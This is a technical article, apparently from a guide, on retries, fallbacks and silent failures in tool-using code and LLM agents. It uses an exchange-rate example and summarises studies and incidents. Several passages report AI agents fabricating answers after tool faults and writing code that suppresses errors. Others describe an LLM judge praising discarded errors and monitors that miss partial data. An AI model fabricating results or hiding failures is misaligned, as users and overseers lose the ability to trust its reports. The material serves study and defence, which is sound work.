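Even version 5 can fail, and the code that calls it has to handle the failure. The quickest way to prevent a crash is also the most dangerous.

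```python
try:
    rate = get_rate("EUR", "JPY", day)["rate"]
except Exception:
    rate = 1.0
```

With this handler, 500 euros become 500 yen whenever the lookup fails, and nobody sees an error. A better handler catches only the failures it is meant to handle and passes on what went wrong.

```python
try:
    rate = get_rate("EUR", "JPY", day)["rate"]
except requests.RequestException as err:
    raise RateUnavailable(f"both sources failed for EUR/JPY on {day}") from err
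```

This version still stops the program, but it leaves a report that a person or an agent can use. A handler is worth adding if it does something useful, such as deleting a half-written file, choosing a suitable fallback or explaining the failure; otherwise, the original error is more informative.

It is easy to catch too many errors even without `except Exception`. Version 4 raises a `LookupError` when it finds no rate in the past week, and a caller might catch that error and print "no rate that week". But in Python a `KeyError`, the error for a missing dictionary entry, is a kind of `LookupError`. If the service renamed its "rates" field, every lookup would fail with a `KeyError`, and the program would report that no rates existed. A separate exception class for missing rates would let the caller catch only that case.

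Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2026) go further in *El Agente Forjador* and ban most recovery code from their tools. Their coding agents write Python tools for problems in quantum chemistry and quantum dynamics. The prompts include a rule headed "No silent failures or fallback behaviour". A tool must raise an error rather than return a default value, suppress a warning or try to recover by itself. It must also check the types of its inputs and outputs each time it runs.

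Version 5 of the exchange-rate tool would break that rule. The rule makes sense in El Agente Forjador because an agent runs the tools and can edit them. If a tool switched to a cruder method without reporting it, the agent would never learn that the better one was broken. When a script runs every morning without an agent, nobody is there to repair it, so the code has to handle any recovery and record that it happened.

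### Checks on the output

All the additions so far respond to an empty result, an error or a bad input, so they don't detect a wrong rate in the right format. An output check compares the result with something already known about the right answer.

```python
if abs(rate / previous - 1) > 0.10:
    raise ValueError(f"{rate} is more than 10% away from the last rate, {previous}")
```

This would catch a source that quotes the pair the wrong way round. If a euro costs 1.10 dollars, the inverted rate is about 0.91, which is 17% lower, so a limit of 20% would miss it. Fetching the reverse rate from the same source and multiplying the two wouldn't catch the error either, because two inverted rates still multiply to one.

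A tighter limit catches more errors but raises more false alarms. In January 2015 the Swiss franc rose by more than 10% against the euro in a single day, and the check would have rejected the correct rate. If a wrong value is stored as the previous rate, the tool will also reject the correct rates that follow.

Many agent tasks have no such simple property to test, so developers use another model as the checker. Prabhu and colleagues tried this with GPT-5-mini on the classified-ads tasks, without the discovered tools. Having a separate model review the agent's claim of success raised the success rate from 57.5% to 59.4%, or about four tasks. The average number of steps rose from 8.9 to 11.0, a large increase for a gain of about two points, although a wrong claim of success may do more harm than a few extra steps.

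### Two revision histories

*Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Bhat, Mohsin and Aali, 2026) includes summaries of a tool-using program before and after revision. The program guides a smaller model through tasks from LiveMCPBench, a benchmark that requires agents to find the right tools in a large collection. The researchers wrote the original program by hand. It splits the task into requests. For each request, it finds candidate tools, picks one, fills in the parameters, calls the tool and checks whether the request is complete.

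Claude Sonnet 4.5 extracted possible rules from a larger model's successful runs, and an automated search tried adding them to the program. The rules the search kept include most of the additions described above.

| Rule added to the program | Kind of addition |
| --- | --- |
| After a validation error, correct the parameters using the error message and retry | Retry with a changed input |
| Use only values that come from the task or from a tool's result | Input validation |
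| Never repeat a search unchanged | Adaptive parameters |
| After an empty result, switch to a more direct query or a known identifier | Adaptive parameters |
| After an error, try a different approach | Fallback |
| Stop using a source that fails to connect | Error handling |
| Don't count an empty result as a success | Output check |

With Nemotron 3.5 Lightning as the model, the revised program solved 50.5% of the benchmark's 95 tasks, compared with 37.9% for the original program and 42.1% for the model without any program. The revised program therefore solved twelve more tasks than the original, which had lowered the model's score, and eight more than the model alone. For another model, Nemotron 3 Nano, the revised program made no difference to the score. These are single runs, and they don't separate the effects of individual rules.

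The program also takes more computation to run than the model by itself. On two customer-service benchmarks, Bhat and colleagues found that it used 4.7 to 9.8 times as much per task. Most of the program's operations are separate calls to a small language model, with a check on each output, and a task takes 100 or more of these calls.

In *Self-Evolving Coding Agents: From Digital Programs to Physical-World Intelligence*, Gao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had a coding agent revise a pick-and-place tool for a simulated two-armed robot folding a long-sleeved shirt. Each attempt took three calls to the tool, one for each sleeve and one for the body. A human operator chose the target pixels in the camera image for every call, so the results measure the tool and not the agent's ability to see where to grasp. The researchers replayed each version of the tool from the same five starting positions.

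| Version | What changed | Successes out of 5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| v0 | Starting version, which rejected the shirt as too wide | 0 |
| v1 | Began a pinch grip for thin layers of cloth | 0 |
| v2 | Completed the pinch grip | 0 |
| v3 | Moved the two arms in step | 0 |
| v4 | Tilted the wrists apart | 3 |
| v5 | Released the cloth vertically | 2 |
| v6 | Raised the drop point above the folded layers | 2 |
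| v7 | Set the hover height at the drop point separately | 4 |

The starting version failed because its input check treated the shirt as a rigid object 60 cm wide and refused every call. Each later change addressed a failure the agent had found in the recorded runs, and none was a retry or an error handler. The tool improved because the revised code described cloth and arms more accurately.

The first three revisions left the score at zero because another fault still spoiled the fold. Self-Harness's acceptance rule, which requires more passes on at least one set of tasks, would have rejected all three. When a task needs several repairs before it can succeed, it makes sense to test whether each repair removed the fault it targeted, or to test several repairs together. The drop from three successes to two is a difference of one attempt, which is weak evidence about v5.

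The operator had chosen pixels for three of the five positions after seeing position data related to the official check. In a new test without that data, v7 succeeded from three of the five old positions and four of five new ones.

Gao and colleagues report a revision on a physical robot that is closer to version 4's adaptive window. Early versions of a block-throwing tool opened the gripper on a timer. The recordings showed that the arm lagged a quarter of a second behind its planned motion, so the agent changed the code to open the gripper when the arm's measured position was right, rather than at a fixed time. The agent also had to undo two later versions, one because it commanded a motion faster than the robot's firmware could follow. Even the finished tool got every block into the bowl in only one of three trials.

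### How often agents edit their tools

El Agente Forjador reports how many such edits agents made, but not what each edit contained. Each agent wrote its own tools for a task, ran them and evaluated the result, repeating the last two steps if necessary. The table gives the share of these iterations in which the agent changed or added a tool while working on the task.

| Model and harness | Iterations | Edited an existing tool | Wrote a new tool |
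| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Code | 84 | 6.0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Code | 81 | 1.2% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2-Codex, Codex | 133 | 12.8% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, OpenCode | 98 | 12.2% | 30.6% |
| Kimi K2.5, OpenCode | 144 | 13.9% | 29.9% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that stronger models write tools that work the first time, while weaker ones have to patch them. Two results support this conclusion. Kimi K2.5, which had the lowest scores, edited its tools most often. When all five models used a library of tools that Opus 4.6 had built, three made no edits, and the other two made edits in fewer than 4% of iterations.

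Gemini 3.1 Pro doesn't fit the pattern as well. It scored 86.7% on the chemistry tasks, almost the same as Opus 4.6 at 86.6%, but it edited existing tools twice as often and frequently wrote new ones. The models also ran in different harnesses, and the two that often wrote new tools both used OpenCode, so some of the difference may come from the harness.

The counts leave out the repairs that agents made before a tool entered the library. An agent first rewrites each new tool until it passes its tests, and a reviewing agent can send it back. In one published example, the reviewer found three errors in the algorithm. A low count during use can therefore mean that the tools were already good or that agents missed their errors, because an agent edits a tool only when something looks wrong.

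### Retrying an action that changes something

All five versions of `get_rate` only read data, so repeating a call does no harm. But when a refund request times out, the payment service may never have received it, or may have paid the customer and lost the connection before replying. The caller gets the same timeout in both cases, so retrying could pay the customer twice and giving up could leave them unpaid.

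In *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, Xu (2026) tested this problem by injecting faults. An operation is idempotent if running it several times has the same effect as running it once. Xu took 96 recorded model responses that proposed actions such as updating a support ticket, and replayed them through several versions of the software that carries out an agent's actions. A separate log at the target database recorded what happened.

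The three simplest versions repeated the action in 117 of 200 trials with a crash or a duplicate request, while the full version never repeated it. When the database's reply was lost or delayed, each simple version repeated the action in 66 of 100 trials, and the full version again never did. Whether a second request had an effect depended entirely on the kind of action.

| Action, after a lost or delayed reply | Trials | Repeated by each simple version | Repeated by the full version |
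| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Add an alert to a list | 32 | 32 | 0 |
| Create or update a ticket | 34 | 34 | 0 |
| Change a case's status, if it still has the old status | 34 | 0 | 0 |

The repeated status change was safe because the database would change the status only if the case still had its old one. The first request had already changed it, so the database rejected the second. The repeated ticket updates may also have been harmless, since writing the same values again can leave a ticket unchanged. The count is of repeated operations, whether or not they did any damage.

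The full version records each action before sending it and gives it a fixed identifier, and the database will not carry out two actions with the same identifier. After a crash, the software checks the database to see whether the action took place. A simplified version for a refund might look like this.

```python
key = f"refund-{order_id}"                  # one key per refund, not per attempt
for attempt in (1, 2):
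    try:
        return refund(order_id, amount, key=key)
    except requests.Timeout:
        pass
return find_refund(key)                     # ask whether it went through
```

The key has to stay the same across attempts. If the code generated a new one inside the loop, the payment service would treat each attempt as a separate refund. The last line is just as important, because the key prevents a second refund but doesn't show whether the customer received the first. When Xu kept the identifiers but removed the step that checks the database for the outcome, no action ran twice, but all 100 trials with a crash after the action ended with its outcome unknown.

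These safeguards slowed the software. On Linux, the simplest version completed about 319 actions per second and the full version about 42, a difference that hardly matters for a tool that issues a few refunds an hour. The full version also does not mark an action as finished unless a record of it has been stored. When Xu made record storage fail, 75 of 100 actions remained unresolved. A developer has to decide whether stopping there is better than continuing without a record.

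Many of the results are exactly zero or 100% because the software is deterministic and there are only 24 constructed cases. They show that the mechanism works in this setup, where the database was built to respect the identifiers, but it would give no protection with a service that ignores them. The results also don't measure how often real services lose replies.

Bhat and colleagues' programs include simpler safeguards for customer service. Before changing a setting, the program reads the current one and skips the change if it is already in place. This needs no support from the service, but it works only if the earlier change is already visible. The retail program makes a change only after the customer has agreed to the exact values, and it leaves irreversible actions until last. It also rejects the model's claim that an action is done if the model never made the call. A retry is then safe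 because the program's own record shows no earlier attempt.

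## When a retry or fallback helps and when it hides a failure

Every run of tool-using code either returns a correct result, reports that it could not get one (an honest failure), or returns a wrong result with no sign that anything failed (a silent failure). Retries and fallbacks can change which of these outcomes a run has. A success rate doesn't show changes between honest and silent failures because it counts both the same way. A crash rate is worse because it counts silent failures as successes.

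### A thousand calls to the exchange-rate tool

Suppose the exchange-rate tool makes 1,000 calls, of which 900 return the right rate and 100 fail with a visible error. If half of the failures are temporary and one retry fixes half of those, retrying recovers 25 calls and leaves 75 errors.

The code can report those 75 errors or try to fill the gaps. The crudest way to fill them is to return a default, such as a rate of 1.0. Another is to query a backup source. Assume that the backup always returns a value, that this value is right 60% of the time, and that an output check, if the code has one, rejects 80% of the backup's wrong values and none of its right ones.

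| What the code does after an error | Correct | Honest failure | Silent failure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Report it at once | 900 | 100 | 0 |
| Retry once, then report | 925 | 75 | 0 |
| Retry once, then return a default | 925 | 0 | 75 |
| Retry once, then use the backup unchecked | 970 | 0 | 30 |
| Retry once, then use the backup with a check | 970 | 24 | 6 |

The retry takes a little time and produces no wrong answers, because it sends the same request to the same source. A second retry would help less. If it also got past half of the remaining temporary faults, about 12 more calls would succeed, but the 50 lasting faults would remain.

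The default produces no correct answers and replaces 75 errors, which somebody could have acted on, with wrong rates that nobody will notice. The unchecked backup rescues 45 calls but returns 30 wrong rates. The check turns 24 of those wrong rates back into errors.

If the only test is whether the code crashed, the default and the unchecked backup both pass on all 1,000 calls, while the checked backup passes on 976. A revision loop using that test would select a tool that returns 75 made-up rates over one that gets 970 right and raises an error on most of the rest.

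### How accurate a fallback has to be

Whether 45 extra right answers are worth 30 wrong ones depends on what a wrong answer costs. Let a right answer be worth 1 and an honest failure 0, and let a wrong answer cost $c$. A fallback with accuracy $a$ is then worth, on average,

$$a - c(1-a)$$

per call. Using it without a check beats reporting the error when this is above zero, which means

$$a > \frac{c}{1+c}.$$

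The same rule appears in work on when a language model should answer a question or admit that it doesn't know. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes telling models to answer only if their confidence exceeds a threshold $t$, with a penalty of $t/(1-t)$ points for a mistake, which is the formula above solved for the penalty. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) uses penalties of 1, 3 and 4 points, which imply thresholds of 50%, 75% and 80%.

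The backup that is right 60% of the time breaks even when a wrong rate does 1.5 times as much harm as a right one does good. It is good enough for a traveller who wants a rough idea of a restaurant bill. If a wrong rate on an invoice does ten times as much harm as a right one does good, the backup needs to be right 91% of the time. A default that is never right does more harm than good if a wrong rate does any harm at all.

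If its answers are checked, a backup can be less accurate and still be worth using. When the check catches a share $d$ of the wrong values, the average becomes $a - c(1-a)(1-d)$. In the example, the checked backup gives 45 right answers and 6 wrong ones, so it is worth using if a wrong answer does less than 7.5 times as much harm as a right one does good. Real checks also reject some right answers, and each one rejected lowers the total by 1.

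A reported failure may also do harm. A payroll run that stops the night before payday is a serious problem even if its error message is clear. If a reported failure does harm $h$, the threshold drops to $(c-h)/(1+c)$. With $c = 3$ and $h = 1$, a fallback needs to be right only half the time instead of three quarters. Nobody will know these values precisely, but you can usually tell whether $c$ is nearer to 1 or to 100.

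### Sources that fail together

The accuracy in the rule is the backup's accuracy on the calls where the main source has failed, which can be much lower than its usual accuracy. Two rate services may buy their data from the same provider, or both may mishandle the same odd request. Suppose the backup's accuracy falls from 60% to 40% when the main source is down. The 75 calls then yield 30 right rates and 45 wrong ones, and even at $c = 1$ reporting the errors would be better.

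In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 programs from one specification for a simple anti-missile system, which decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. Each program had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment, then ran on a million more.

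Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on less than 1% of the tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests. The test statistic that Knight and Leveson report implies that independent failures would have produced about 126 such tests, roughly a tenth as many.

In Knight and Leveson's tables, program 8 failed on 323 tests. Program 20 would have been useless as a fallback for those tests because it failed on all of them too, even though it was right on 99.9% of tests overall. This pair is extreme, and most of the pairs they tabulate never failed together. But the programs' individual success rates would not have shown which pairs did.

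The shared mistakes came from parts of the problem that were hard for everyone. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong results when the computer rounds the numbers. Three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer overlooked one of these cases.

These were short programs for one problem. Knight and Leveson concluded that redundancy may add less reliability than the assumption of independence predicts, not that it is useless. Supporters of redundant programming criticized the experiment, and Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. Butler and Finelli later argued in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify the independence assumption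 at the reliability that life-critical software needs. If an agent writes both the main method and the fallback, they may fail together more often than the programs by 27 separate students did, since one model is likely to misread a specification the same way twice.

A fallback can also cause the failure it is meant to prevent. Amazon's *Avoiding fallback in distributed systems*, an essay by the engineer Jacob Gabrielson, describes an outage from around 2001. Amazon's website had begun to show delivery times for every product. The database that supplied them was too slow for the site's traffic, so each web server kept recent answers in a local cache and queried the database directly if the cache failed.

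The fallback worked for months. Then the caches all failed at about the same time, every server queried the database, and the database locked up. The whole site went down, and fulfilment centres worldwide, which used the same database, stopped too. Without the fallback, customers would have seen pages with no delivery times.

Simulating the failure of one cache would not have exposed the problem, because one server's extra queries were harmless. According to Gabrielson's 2019 blog post, the essay grew out of an internal document he wrote in 2006, and its position is that Amazon almost never uses fallbacks. Its engineers prefer to make the main path more reliable, or to let the caller handle the error. If they do need a second source, they use it all the time, so that its bugs show up on ordinary days. (Amazon's services carry far more traffic than a typical agent's script, so the overload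 is less of a worry for a script than the untested code is.)

*When Errors Become Narratives* (2026), a study of silent failures in a system that runs LLM agents, reports a smaller case. When the main model provider failed, the system switched to a backup provider, but the day's jobs had already used up the backup's free quota. The backup's reply included this reason, but one layer of software wrapped the reply in a general server error, the next didn't read the contents, and the last kept only a status code. By the top of the stack, nobody could tell why the fallback had failed.

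### What agents do when a tool breaks

When an agent calls a tool directly, the model decides whether to retry, try something else or give up. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026) studied those decisions by breaking tools on purpose. It tested live agents, with a model reading every tool result, and did not test code that agents had saved. But the results show which faults a model overlooks, and an agent can't write a handler for a problem it hasn't noticed.

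Kaynar and colleagues gave the agents 30 tasks with real files, small databases, a local web server and a shell. Every task had a second route to the answer. They used nine kinds of fault. Three, such as timeouts, were temporary and cleared on a retry half the time. The other six, such as a denied permission, never cleared. Four models produced 2,100 runs with a planned fault, and a separate model compared each final answer with the known correct one.

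| Model | Correct | Honest failure | Silent failure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18.9% | 55.2% | 25.9% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 33.0% | 48.4% | 18.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 67.6% | 26.9% | 5.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 62.9% | 18.1% | 19.0% |
| All four | 45.6% | 37.1% | 17.3% |

DeepSeek-V4 and Claude Haiku 4.5 solved almost the same share of tasks, but Haiku presented a wrong answer as fact more than three times as often, a difference that success rate alone doesn't show.

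The kind of fault mattered more than the model. The worst was partial data, where a tool reports success but returns only some of the rows or an otherwise degraded result. Across the four models, 38.3% of those runs ended in a fabricated answer. In one, an agent received half of the sales records, added them up, and reported total revenue of $32,000 when the true figure was $48,750. When a tool denied permission, 78.1% of runs ended in an honest failure and 15.3% in a fabricated answer.

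Kaynar and colleagues then changed only what the tool returned, keeping the tool and the timing of the fault the same. The rate of fabrication depended on the content returned. It was 35.2% of runs with partial data, 19.8% with a valid but empty result, and 16.0% with an explicit denial. The gap was slight for the smallest model, at 37% against 33%.

Among runs with lasting faults, agents that repeated a visibly failing call three or more times fabricated answers 7.0% of the time, compared with 20.7% for those that repeated it at most once. This doesn't mean that retrying prevents fabrication, because agents retry when they see an error, and partial data doesn't produce one. In 91% of the runs where the tool returned partial or malformed data, the agent repeated the call at most once.

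Telling agents to report missing data and never invent values cut fabrication from 17.3% to 13.7% overall. It did not reduce fabrication on partial data (38% before, 40% after), because an agent that believes its data is complete doesn't report anything missing. Removing the agents' written reasoning raised fabrication to 25.6% and did not change the share of correct answers.

A monitor that combines a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, with code checks did better. The model can advise the agent after an error. The code checks whether the final answer's main values appear in the tools' outputs, and recomputes sums, averages and counts from the rows the agent retrieved. If something doesn't match, the agent gets one chance to revise. Fabrication fell from 17.3% to 10.8%, and correct answers rose from 45.6% to 56.3%. When the model's check of the final answer was switched off, leaving only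 the code to check it, fabrication was 13.4% and 54.7% of answers were correct.

An earlier monitor only asked a model whether the answer was fabricated. Of the 118 answers it vetoed, 46 were wrong and 39 were correct, which is little better than chance.

The monitor helped least on partial data, where agents needed it most. It lowered fabrication only from 38.3% to 32.1%, and the rate was 40.7% for the version with code checks alone. The monitor starts after an error, and most of these runs had none. Also, if an agent receives only half the rows, their sum still passes a check against the data it received. Detecting the missing rows requires outside information, such as the number of rows the table should have.

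*Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) distinguishes between noticing a fault and recovering from it. Six models worked through 24 multi-step tasks in 1,920 trials. Most trials included a single fault, either a visible error or a corrupted value, such as a number off by 20% to 60% or a list with one item missing.

Agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of trials with a visible error and 58.8% of trials with a corrupted value. They also reported a problem in 26.8% of trials where the call had succeeded, so in some of the corrupted-value trials they may have reported a problem without detecting the corruption.

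One group of trials added an instruction to check briefly, after every call, whether the result was as expected. With the instruction, detection of corrupted values went from 60.6% to 59.6%. The trials tested only one such sentence on two versions of one model, so a better instruction might work, but the result agrees with Kaynar and colleagues' finding on partial data.

Reasoning models, which write out long deliberations before answering, noticed faults 9.3 points less often than the ordinary versions of the same models. They changed their next action 10.4 points more often but recovered no more often. An agent that often changes its actions after errors can therefore easily look more careful than it is.

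### When the service reports success

Partial data and corrupted values also occur outside the laboratory. In *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*, Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi (2026) sent slightly wrong requests to 15 public research services, and 11 of them answered at least one without reporting an error. Ten ignored a misnamed filter and returned the count for the whole collection, which in one case was 691 times too large. Some of the 900 calls that "succeeded" in the exchange-rate example could be silent failures like these.

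Retrying can't help if the service gives the same wrong answer each time. In tests with seven open models and faults that never cleared, agents gave a wrong count in 74.0% of runs without protection and 74.4% when the harness sent every call twice. On another benchmark, where some faults affected only the first call, sending every call twice was the best method tested, but it also repeated bookings, payments and messages an average of 2.36 times per run.

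Dip and colleagues instead check whether the counts are consistent with one another. The number of human liver samples plus the number of human samples from other organs must equal the number of human samples. If there are 120 human samples and the service ignores the organ filter, all three queries return 120, so the two organ counts add up to 240 instead of 120. The harness sends the extra queries itself.

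What the harness does after a failed check matters as much as the check does.

| Response to a failed check | Wrong answers |
| --- | --- |
| None, no check | 74.0% |
| Warn the agent | 70.1% |
| Warn it, and allow "cannot be determined" as an answer | 18.2% |
| Withhold the value | 1.7% |

The warnings lowered the agents' stated confidence, and 40% of the wrong answers given after a warning mentioned it, but the agents still gave the number. The effect of a warning varied widely across three newer models, all versions of GPT-5.6. It cut the rate of wrong answers from 89.4% to 11.3% for one model and slightly increased it for another. Withholding the value brought the rate below 1.5% for all three.

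Withholding answers under these faults reduced correct answers from 16.4% to 2.4%, because the harness mostly reported that it could not determine the count. By the cost rule, withholding is still better if a wrong answer does more than about a fifth as much harm as a right answer does good.

Dip and colleagues also tried a true fallback, which counted again in a different way after a check failed. It recovered the right count 57.3% of the time on the faults they had designed it for. They then wrote six new kinds of fault and ran 216 tasks through the software without a model.

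| Method | Correct | Honest failure | Wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No protection | 84 | 0 | 132 |
| Withhold the value | 41 | 122 | 53 |
| Recount by another route | 79 | 35 | 102 |

The recount gave 38 more right answers than withholding did, but also 49 more wrong ones, all labeled "verified". It is the better choice only if a wrong answer does less than about 0.8 times as much harm as a right one does good, and a false label probably increases the harm. The 53 errors that remained when the harness withheld values came from faults that the check could not detect.

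A tool can help a model fail honestly by reporting the error. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) gave Gemini 2.5 Flash 688 questions whose answers its tool never returned. When the tool reported an error, the model never misled the user. When the tool reported "ok" but had blanked out the value, the model misled the user 45.3% of the time by inventing a value, passing on the blanked-out one, or giving a false reason for not answering.

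Requiring the model to write a status line, OK or FAILED, before each answer cut misleading answers from 14.10% to 0.87% across all the faults. Kraishan's general instruction to check results had no effect, perhaps because it didn't give the model a specific way to record a failure, as the status line did. However, the two studies used different models and tasks.

### Silent fallbacks in the code agents write

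A silent failure in saved code can repeat every day with no model checking the output. Developers often complain that coding agents write code that fails this way. Goedecke, in *AI coding agents rely too much on fallbacks*, describes building a system to group wiki pages by topic with the Louvain method, an algorithm that finds clusters in a network. Agents given such a job usually add a simpler fallback in case the method fails, such as grouping the pages alphabetically. Someone testing the system may then be measuring the alphabetical version without knowing it.

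A revision loop could make the same mistake and start adjusting a method that is in fact crashing.

DAPLab, a research group at Columbia University, built more than 15 applications with five coding tools and found that the agents repeatedly suppressed errors to keep an application running. One application was a journal that used a language model to summarise each entry. The agent had used a placeholder instead of a real access key, so every request failed, and the user saw a fixed sentence that began "Today was a good day". DAPLab's examples do not show how common the problem is.

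Parris (2026), in *AIRA*, tried to count instances of code that hides failures, such as a function that returns "ok" after failing to save data. A scanner with fixed rules searched 955 files attributed to AI and 955 human-written files of similar length in the same languages. The AI-attributed files averaged 0.435 serious findings per file, compared with 0.242 for the human-written files.

The largest difference was in exception handling, with 263 findings in agents' code and 185 in people's. For scattered fallbacks, the counts were 33 and 35. The data support the complaint that agents catch too many exceptions, but not that they write more fallbacks than people do, at least in the form the scanner detects.

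The evidence has other limits. Parris designed the rules around the theory that AI code hides failures, and some of the patterns are harmless in context. The two groups of files may also come from different kinds of project. In an earlier comparison of 300 files from each group, the excess was much smaller, and it nearly disappeared among Python files. A moderate difference in exception handling seems likely, but the factor of 1.8 could easily change with other files or rules.

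In a separate test on a private enterprise system built with AI assistance, Parris had a language model inspect code that the scanner had also searched. The scanner had failed one file on seven checks and another on eight, and the model passed both files on all of them. The test covered only one model and a few files, but the result is consistent with what happened in Wahi's loop, where the judge praised discarded errors as defensive programming.

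### The training explanation is a conjecture

Many developers suspect that training teaches models to overuse fallbacks. Reinforcement learning scores a model's attempts and makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy (2025) joked that whatever laboratories were doing during reinforcement learning had left models "mortally terrified of exceptions". Goedecke's "best guess" is that code with fallbacks succeeds more often in training, so models learn to add them. Parris proposes a similar explanation, in which human raters dislike a crash more than a wrong result.

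Some published training methods contain such an incentive. *CodeRL* (2022), *SecureCodeRL* (2026) and *RLPF* (2026) all score a program that crashes lower than one that runs but produces the wrong output.

| Training method | Crashes | Runs, wrong output | Passes every test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CodeRL | −0.6 | −0.3 | 1.0 |
| SecureCodeRL | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| RLPF | 0.05 | 0.10 | Separate reward |

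In the cost rule, $c$ is negative here. Under CodeRL's scores, a wrong answer scores 0.3 higher than a crash, so replacing a crash with a fallback raises the score even if the fallback is never right. In SecureCodeRL, a program that would have crashed can triple its score by catching the exception and printing any output.

Partial credit makes sense because most programs fail early in training, and a model learns faster if a nearly correct program scores higher than one that is far from working. In CodeRL and SecureCodeRL, a correct program still scores much higher than a wrong one.

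The incentive exists in these published methods, but it may not have shaped the commercial models people complain about, whose makers have not published their full training rewards. The most direct test would compare the same model before and after this training, and Parris lists a similar comparison as future work. Models may also have learned broad exception handlers from human code, which contains many of them.

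A revision loop whose only feedback is crashes creates the same incentive, whatever the model learned earlier.

### What to write instead

A fallback should run only after an error it can fix, and the result should show that the fallback was used. If the fallback also fails, or its answer fails a check, the code should stop and report what happened. The exchange-rate tool can do all of this with a few more lines of code.

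```python
def get_rate(base, quote, day, previous):
    wanted = check(base, quote, day)
    try:
        return latest(CENTRAL_BANK, base, quote, wanted) | {"degraded": False}
    except (requests.Timeout, requests.ConnectionError) as err:
        cause = err                         # an outage: the backup may help
    try:
        result = latest(MARKET_FEED, base, quote, wanted)
    except (requests.RequestException, LookupError) as err:
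        raise RateUnavailable(f"main: {cause!r}; backup: {err!r}") from err
    if abs(result["rate"] / previous - 1) > 0.10:
        raise RateUnavailable(
            f"main: {cause!r}; backup gave {result['rate']}, last rate {previous}")
    return result | {"degraded": True, "reason": repr(cause)}
```

The first handler catches only timeouts and failed connections, because switching sources after a renamed field or a rejected request would hide a bug that someone needs to fix. The second handler catches more, which is safe because it always raises its own error. Both error messages include the original cause, which was lost as errors were passed up in *When Errors Become Narratives*.

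The checks themselves also need monitoring. In the system that study describes, 67 checks passed for months because the software read their code from the wrong field and ran an empty string each time. A check that cannot run should count as a failure.

The `degraded` label lets the caller apply its own cost of a wrong answer, which the tool can't know. A travel app can show the backup rate with a note. A program that issues invoices should refuse it:

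```python
result = get_rate("EUR", "JPY", day, previous)
if result["degraded"]:
    raise RateUnavailable(f"invoice needs the official rate: {result['reason']}")
```

Labeling a rate as a backup has no effect if the next piece of code reads only `result["rate"]`. Leaving a model to decide whether to use the rate is also risky, because the agents in Dip and colleagues' study received warnings and mostly reported the number anyway. When a wrong rate would be expensive, the tool should withhold the backup unless the caller explicitly asks for it.

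## How to test the error paths that revisions add

An error handler runs only when something fails, so a test in which every tool works never reaches it. A revision can therefore add retries, fallbacks and error handlers, and pass the whole test suite without any of the new code running.

Coding agents often leave the error paths they add untested. *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests* (Dipongkor, Baral and colleagues, 2026) examined 4,882 pull requests, or proposed changes to a code repository, from five coding agents. Of those that changed program code, 50.4% changed no tests. For 1,877 merged pull requests, the researchers also ran the project's tests and recorded which of the agent's new lines ran. The tests missed 81.0% of the new Python lines in try/catch blocks and 86.0% of the Java ones.

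The Python figure for error handling is less striking when compared with other new code, since tests also missed 63.1% of new assignments and 73.6% of new method calls. The gap is much larger in Java, where tests missed only 16.1% of assignments, but the 86.0% figure for error handling comes from just 43 lines. Error handling probably gets less testing than other code, though in Python the larger problem is that much of the new code never runs in any test. When agents changed tests along with Python code, coverage of their own changes rose in only 22.5% of cases.

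Untested error handlers can do a lot of damage. In *Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures* (2014), Yuan, Luo and colleagues studied 198 failures in five distributed systems, including the database HBase and the Hadoop file system HDFS. Forty-eight were catastrophic, meaning most users lost access or data. In 92% of the catastrophic failures, the software had detected a non-fatal error and then handled it wrongly. Incorrect error handling played a part in 25% of the other failures.

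Many of the mistakes were simple. In HBase, the code for splitting a table removed the old table's metadata, and when the split then failed, the error handler only logged a message, so data disappeared. In HDFS, a handler meant for one kind of version mismatch caught every exception and shut the process down, so a glitch in the central server stopped every storage machine. Yuan and colleagues estimate that simple tests of the error handling could have exposed the faults behind 58% of the catastrophic failures.

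These figures don't show how often handlers are wrong, because a sample of failures contains no handlers that worked. But the Hadoop developers were already injecting errors into their systems and still missed these bugs. Yuan and colleagues therefore suggest starting from an existing handler and working backwards to a test that reaches it. That is easy after a revision, because the diff shows which handlers are new.

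### A test for every new branch

The procedure has six steps.

1. List the new branches: each handler, retry, fallback and early return, and the failing side of each check.
2. Inject a fault that forces each branch to run.
3. Compare the result with an answer you already know. Depending on the fault, that is the right value, a backup value with a label, or a particular error.
4. Remove the handler and run the test again. It should now fail.
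5. Rerun the ordinary cases without faults.
6. Once the code is in use, count how often each fallback runs.

The third step matters because a handler that returns a made-up value also avoids a crash. If the test still passes after you remove the handler, either the fault never reached it or other code already deals with the problem. In the second case, you can delete the handler.

The ordinary cases need to be rerun because recovery code can also change normal behaviour. For example, a check may reject a valid input, or a fallback may take over when the main source is only slow.

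*AgentCheck* (Mazumder and Lia, 2026) describes a program that does much of this for live agents. It records every tool response during a normal run, then replays the run with one response changed. A developer can switch on a fix and replay the same fault. For the weakest of the five agents tested, adding a retry raised the pass rate on timeouts from 3 in 10 to 10 in 10. When the tool returned stale data, that agent passed only 3 or 4 times in 10 with any of the fixes.

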